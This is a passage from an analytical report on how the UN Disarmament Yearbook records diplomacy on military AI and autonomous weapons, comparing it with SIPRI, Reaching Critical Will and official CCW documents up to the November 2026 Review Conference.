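Armed forces also use AI for many purposes besides weapons, such as helping commanders make decisions. SIPRI's own yearbook cites two 2024 studies of software that does this. The Group's mandate covers such AI only if it forms part of a weapon.

In the 2023 preview edition, the chapter on emerging issues covers AI outside weapons only in its civilian uses. The United Nations reported on a workshop in Malmö, Sweden, for students and young practitioners, and advertised a podcast on how people might misuse civilian AI. Military AI first appears as a separate subject in the 2024 volume. Earlier volumes may mention it in passing, but the General Assembly had no resolution on it before 2024.

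That resolution is 79/239, on AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, three weeks after most of the other disarmament texts, because its budget committee had to review the cost first. UNODA explained in two sentences that the Assembly had acknowledged that military AI may affect peace and security, and had asked the Secretary-General for a report concentrating on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. UNODA did not name the sponsors or give the vote.

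On paper, therefore, the split is fairly clear, with weapons staying with the Group and the Austrian resolution and everything else going to the new process. In practice the two overlap, and the preamble to resolution 79/62 itself urges states to address military uses of AI and autonomy "more comprehensively".

Other UN bodies took up the subject in 2024 as well, and UNODA reported on them in different parts of the volume:

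- In the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in September, states promised to keep assessing the risks of military AI. They also promised to advance *discussions* on autonomous weapons urgently, a safer word than negotiations.
- An annex to the Pact set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. UNODA did not say whether either would deal with military uses.
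- The Disarmament Commission, which makes recommendations to the Assembly, began a three-year discussion of emerging technologies. One of its working groups spent a meeting on AI and on autonomous and uncrewed systems, and later heard from in den Bosch. It adopted only a procedural report, and most states used their opening statements to talk about nuclear issues.
- In the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, Pakistan proposed a new agenda item on military AI and autonomous weapons. There was no consensus for it. Several members thought the existing agenda could accommodate the subject, though they disagreed about where.

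The last of these is a small but useful record of a dispute. UNODA named the state that made the proposal and explained the alternatives, but did not say who supported them. It could have covered the rolling text in the same way.

Some of the diplomacy on military AI happened outside the UN. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* describes a summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, the second in a series on responsible military AI, which drew representatives from 90 countries. Unlike the Group, it covered the full range of military uses and was open to non-binding measures. The text of the preview edition's chapter on emerging issues does not mention the summit, though the chapter opens with a photograph of the winners of a youth competition at an awards ceremony in Seoul on 10 September.

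### How much space military AI gets

In the full 2024 volume, UNODA gave outer space, cybersecurity, missiles and armed drones their own headings in the chapter on emerging issues, but not military AI. Length cannot explain the omission, because the section on missiles is a single paragraph about one meeting in Berlin. Military AI appears only in parts of sentences in that chapter and in short passages in the chapter on disarmament machinery.

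Workshops run by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs are easier to find, with most of a page and a map showing where the participants came from. In 2024 the office held them in Belgium, Estonia and Portugal with SIPRI and European Union funding, and used scenarios to teach young AI practitioners how others might misuse their work. The office described the aim as getting the civilian AI community to help reduce risks to peace. This work is worthwhile, but it addresses a different problem from how armies use AI, and it takes up more room in the volume than the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI.

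SIPRI is the most useful outside check on the Yearbook's account of 2021, but the partnership also means that it is not a complete outsider. Charles Ovink of UNODA, who also contributed to the 2024 Yearbook, and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI lead the project. There is no sign that the partnership has made SIPRI reticent, since Bruun named the objecting states freely. SIPRI has also given AI more space, including a 15-page article by Boulanin in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2024* on governing AI's impact on peace and security.

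## Using the Yearbook as a source

The Yearbook is best for plain facts such as dates, chairs, attendance and document numbers. In the 2024 volume, for example, UNODA reported that Singapore had become the 127th party to the CCW and that Trinidad and Tobago would become the 128th in 2025. This matches the total Ziegler gave in November 2026. But readers will probably not find such facts about the last two years in any volume.

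### Publication dates

UNODA plans to release a preview edition each July and the full edition each September, both covering the previous calendar year. The home page for the latest volume, the *2024 United Nations Disarmament Yearbook*, lists July and September 2025 for the two editions. Under the old schedule, which the United Nations still describes in its online library, the resolutions came out in early spring and the narrative in early autumn. The new schedule is slightly faster, mainly because it includes a short narrative in July.

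The release date of the 2024 volume depends on the copy. The office's own catalogue gives 30 September 2025 for UNODA's *Disarmament Yearbook, Volume 49, 2024* (2025). The UN's online library dates the chapter that covers the CCW, UNODA's *Conventional weapons* (2025), to December 2025. One bookseller gives 6 March 2026 for the paperback, UNODA's *United Nations Disarmament Yearbook 2024* (2026). UNODA seems to have kept to its schedule online, but anyone relying on a printed copy waited about 16 months for an account of the November 2024 meeting.

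The volume for 2025 will be the fiftieth. On the usual schedule, both editions would have come out by the end of September 2026, but neither seems to be available as of early December. UNODA may have released one without much publicity, but for now the safest assumption is that the Yearbook's record stops at the end of 2024.

### The talks in 2025 and 2026

According to UNODA, the parties gave the Group two sessions in 2025, on 3–7 March and 1–5 September. They had hoped it would finish by the end of that year, but it did not. The UN's transcripts site has a page for another session on 2–6 March 2026 (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, mentions a further meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in the two months before late October.

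The Seventh Review Conference followed on 16–20 November. A few days earlier, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be "another missed opportunity". Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, as Løvold reported from Geneva. At least some of the talks then seem to have taken place off camera, which would leave fewer recordings like those Bruun used to establish who objected to what in 2021.

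Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three quarters of its membership. This was not enough under the consensus rule, because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

The conference ended on the Saturday morning with a compromise that states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is still undecided. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that the Group will keep drafting until 2028 and will itself recommend whether the text should be binding. The article dates the decision to 20 November, while Løvold dates it to the 21st, presumably because the last day ran past midnight.

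Supporters of a treaty were unimpressed. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result an "empty agreement". In Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, the coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that armies were already using the technology and that delay put civilians at risk. Their criticism is fair, since a state that opposes a binding protocol can presumably block the Group's recommendation as well. But the new wording goes slightly further, because it requires the Group to write the instrument, while the 2023 mandate called only for "elements of an instrument".

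No available volume covers any of this. On the usual schedule, UNODA will publish its first account of the Review Conference in a preview in July 2027, and if that preview is as short as the last one, the details won't appear until September. The latest General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons that UNODA mentions in any available volume is the one on resolution 79/62 in December 2024. Readers need the resolutions database for the Assembly's votes in 2025 and 2026.

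### Preview edition and full edition

In the preview edition for 2024, the chapter on emerging issues has one paragraph on the Group's work and refers the reader to chapter 3 for more. In the short online version of chapter 3, UNODA covers small arms, ammunition stores and homemade bombs, but does not mention the Group or even the CCW. Readers who follow the reference therefore need the full edition, where the section on the Group is on pages 127–128.

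UNODA probably makes the preview from the overviews that open each chapter of the full edition. The overview of nuclear weapons, for example, has the same text in both. Someone probably copied the reference to chapter 3 from the full edition without checking that it still worked in the preview.

The preview is much shorter than the full edition. Its Chapter 3 has 8 pages instead of 61, and its chapter on emerging issues has 6 instead of 29. On autonomous weapons, these shorter chapters leave out the chair's name, the length of the sessions, UNODA's explanation for the lack of a final report, and the dispute over observers at the November meeting.

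Even in the full edition, both passages are worth reading because they differ slightly. In chapter 5, UNODA wrote that the Group's work should take into account "the example of existing Protocols" under the CCW, but it left this out of chapter 3. The phrase would matter to a supporter of a treaty because those protocols are binding. UNODA also described one part of the rolling text as "prohibitions and restrictions" in chapter 3 and as "possible prohibitions and regulations" in chapter 5. The rolling text itself is the best source for the exact wording.

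Some figures also changed between the editions. In the short chapter, UNODA counted 65 states that reported their arms transfers to the UN in 2024. In the full edition it counted 69, which matches the sum of the regional totals. The increase is probably due to late reports. Neither figure concerns autonomous weapons, but the change is a good reason to take numbers from the full edition.

It is also easy to cite the wrong edition. The PDFs of both editions have the same title page, sales number and ISBNs, and the title page doesn't include the word "preview". The map of UNODA's AI workshops is on page 40 of the preview, but page 40 of the full edition is in the chapter on nuclear weapons. A citation therefore needs to specify the edition.

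The Yearbook's website offers machine translations into many languages, and official translations are to follow in the UN's six official languages. Anyone quoting a version other than the English should check whether it is a machine translation or an official one.

### From a sentence to a document and a vote

In the 2019 volume's entry on autonomous weapons, UNODA wrote that the parties had endorsed the eleven guiding principles, but it did not print them.

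1. The footnote leads to the report of the November 2019 meeting, CCW/MSP/2019/9. The parts of this symbol stand for the treaty, the annual meeting of its parties, the year, and the document's number in that year's series.
2. The UN's online document system finds the report by its symbol, in any of the six official languages. The full text of the principles is in annex III.
3. The natural next step is to look for the vote, but there was none, because the parties to the CCW decide by consensus. The resolutions database covers only the General Assembly.

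To find a vote, the reader has to start with the resolution number, which appears in the Yearbook's text about New York. In the 2024 volume, UNODA wrote that "a large majority" had adopted resolution 79/62. The first number is the General Assembly session, numbered by subtracting 1945 from the year it opened, so session 79 opened in 2024. The entry for resolution 62 of that session should list the sponsors and the voting pattern, including the result of 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions.

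A resolution's committee vote is easily mistaken for its Assembly vote. The First Committee votes on a draft in the autumn and the full Assembly votes again later, usually in December. The totals can differ because some delegations miss one of the votes or change their minds. The Assembly's figure is the correct figure to cite for an adopted resolution, but the committee's is still useful for drafts and amendments that failed there. A vote on a single paragraph is also easily confused with the vote on the whole text, which a state may support even if it opposes the paragraph.

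The references in the 2024 volume are less useful. In its passage on the Group, UNODA replaced footnotes with document symbols in brackets, some with paragraph numbers, and linked them in the online version. These lead to the parties' 2023 decision and the Group's agenda, which set out the Group's task but do not record what it did. The passage does not cite the chair's summaries of the two 2024 sessions, which are probably the closest thing to an official account of the discussions, since the Group adopted no report that year. A United Nations document covering 26–30 August, apparently the second summary, gives the symbol of the first as CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.6.

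### Other accounts of the same meetings

The main alternatives are the Group's own reports, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* and the SIPRI Yearbook.

| Publication | Who writes it | How soon it appears | Detail on the talks | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Disarmament Yearbook | UNODA staff, some of whom also serve the CCW | July and September of the next year | A few paragraphs, with document symbols | Avoids blaming states in the CCW; gives the Secretary-General's opinions |
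| The Group's reports | The chair and secretariat draft, and delegations agree the text | At the end of a session, if there is consensus | Agreed conclusions in full | Only what no state objected to |
| *CCW Report* | Campaigners who follow the sessions | Within days | Positions state by state | Openly in favour of a treaty |
| SIPRI Yearbook | Researchers | Around the following summer | Analysis, with states named | Independent, though SIPRI works with UNODA on AI |

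Some of these sources appear much sooner than others. Varella published her editorial on the Group's August 2024 session on 5 September, six days after the session closed, and UNODA's full edition followed more than a year later. SIPRI is not much faster than UNODA. A bookseller expected its 768-page yearbook covering 2025, SIPRI (2026), around 25 August 2026.

The Yearbook's account of the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024 shows how much detail can go missing. UNODA wrote that after the dispute over observers, delegations gave general statements and exchanged views on "various issues". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*, a group of 46 states used the meeting to express deep concern about reports that Russia was failing to meet its obligations under the CCW in Ukraine. That was half as many states as the 92 parties UNODA counted at the meeting, but the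 Yearbook's account doesn't mention their concern.

This does not make the *CCW Report* better for every purpose. Varella found the week very discouraging, but someone who wanted no new rules might have called it a success. Her organisation's lists of who said what are more useful than its assessments. The official report is still the best source for the wording of a decision, and the Yearbook is often the quickest way to find that report's document symbol.

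### Who uses the Yearbook

There is little evidence about the Yearbook's readership. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reported that its main website had over 600,000 visitors in 2024, but the Yearbook has its own website, and the figure does not show how many of those visitors read a volume. The office's list of intended readers, from diplomats to the general public, is not evidence of who actually reads the Yearbook.

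Citations in scholarly work on autonomous weapons would be some evidence of how much the Yearbook is used, but they would probably understate it. A careful researcher who finds a document through the Yearbook will usually cite the document rather than the Yearbook, as in the lookup above. Download figures for each edition would be more informative, particularly if they showed how many readers of the preview open the full edition. The Secretary-General's reports on the UN's Disarmament Information Programme would be a sensible place to publish them.
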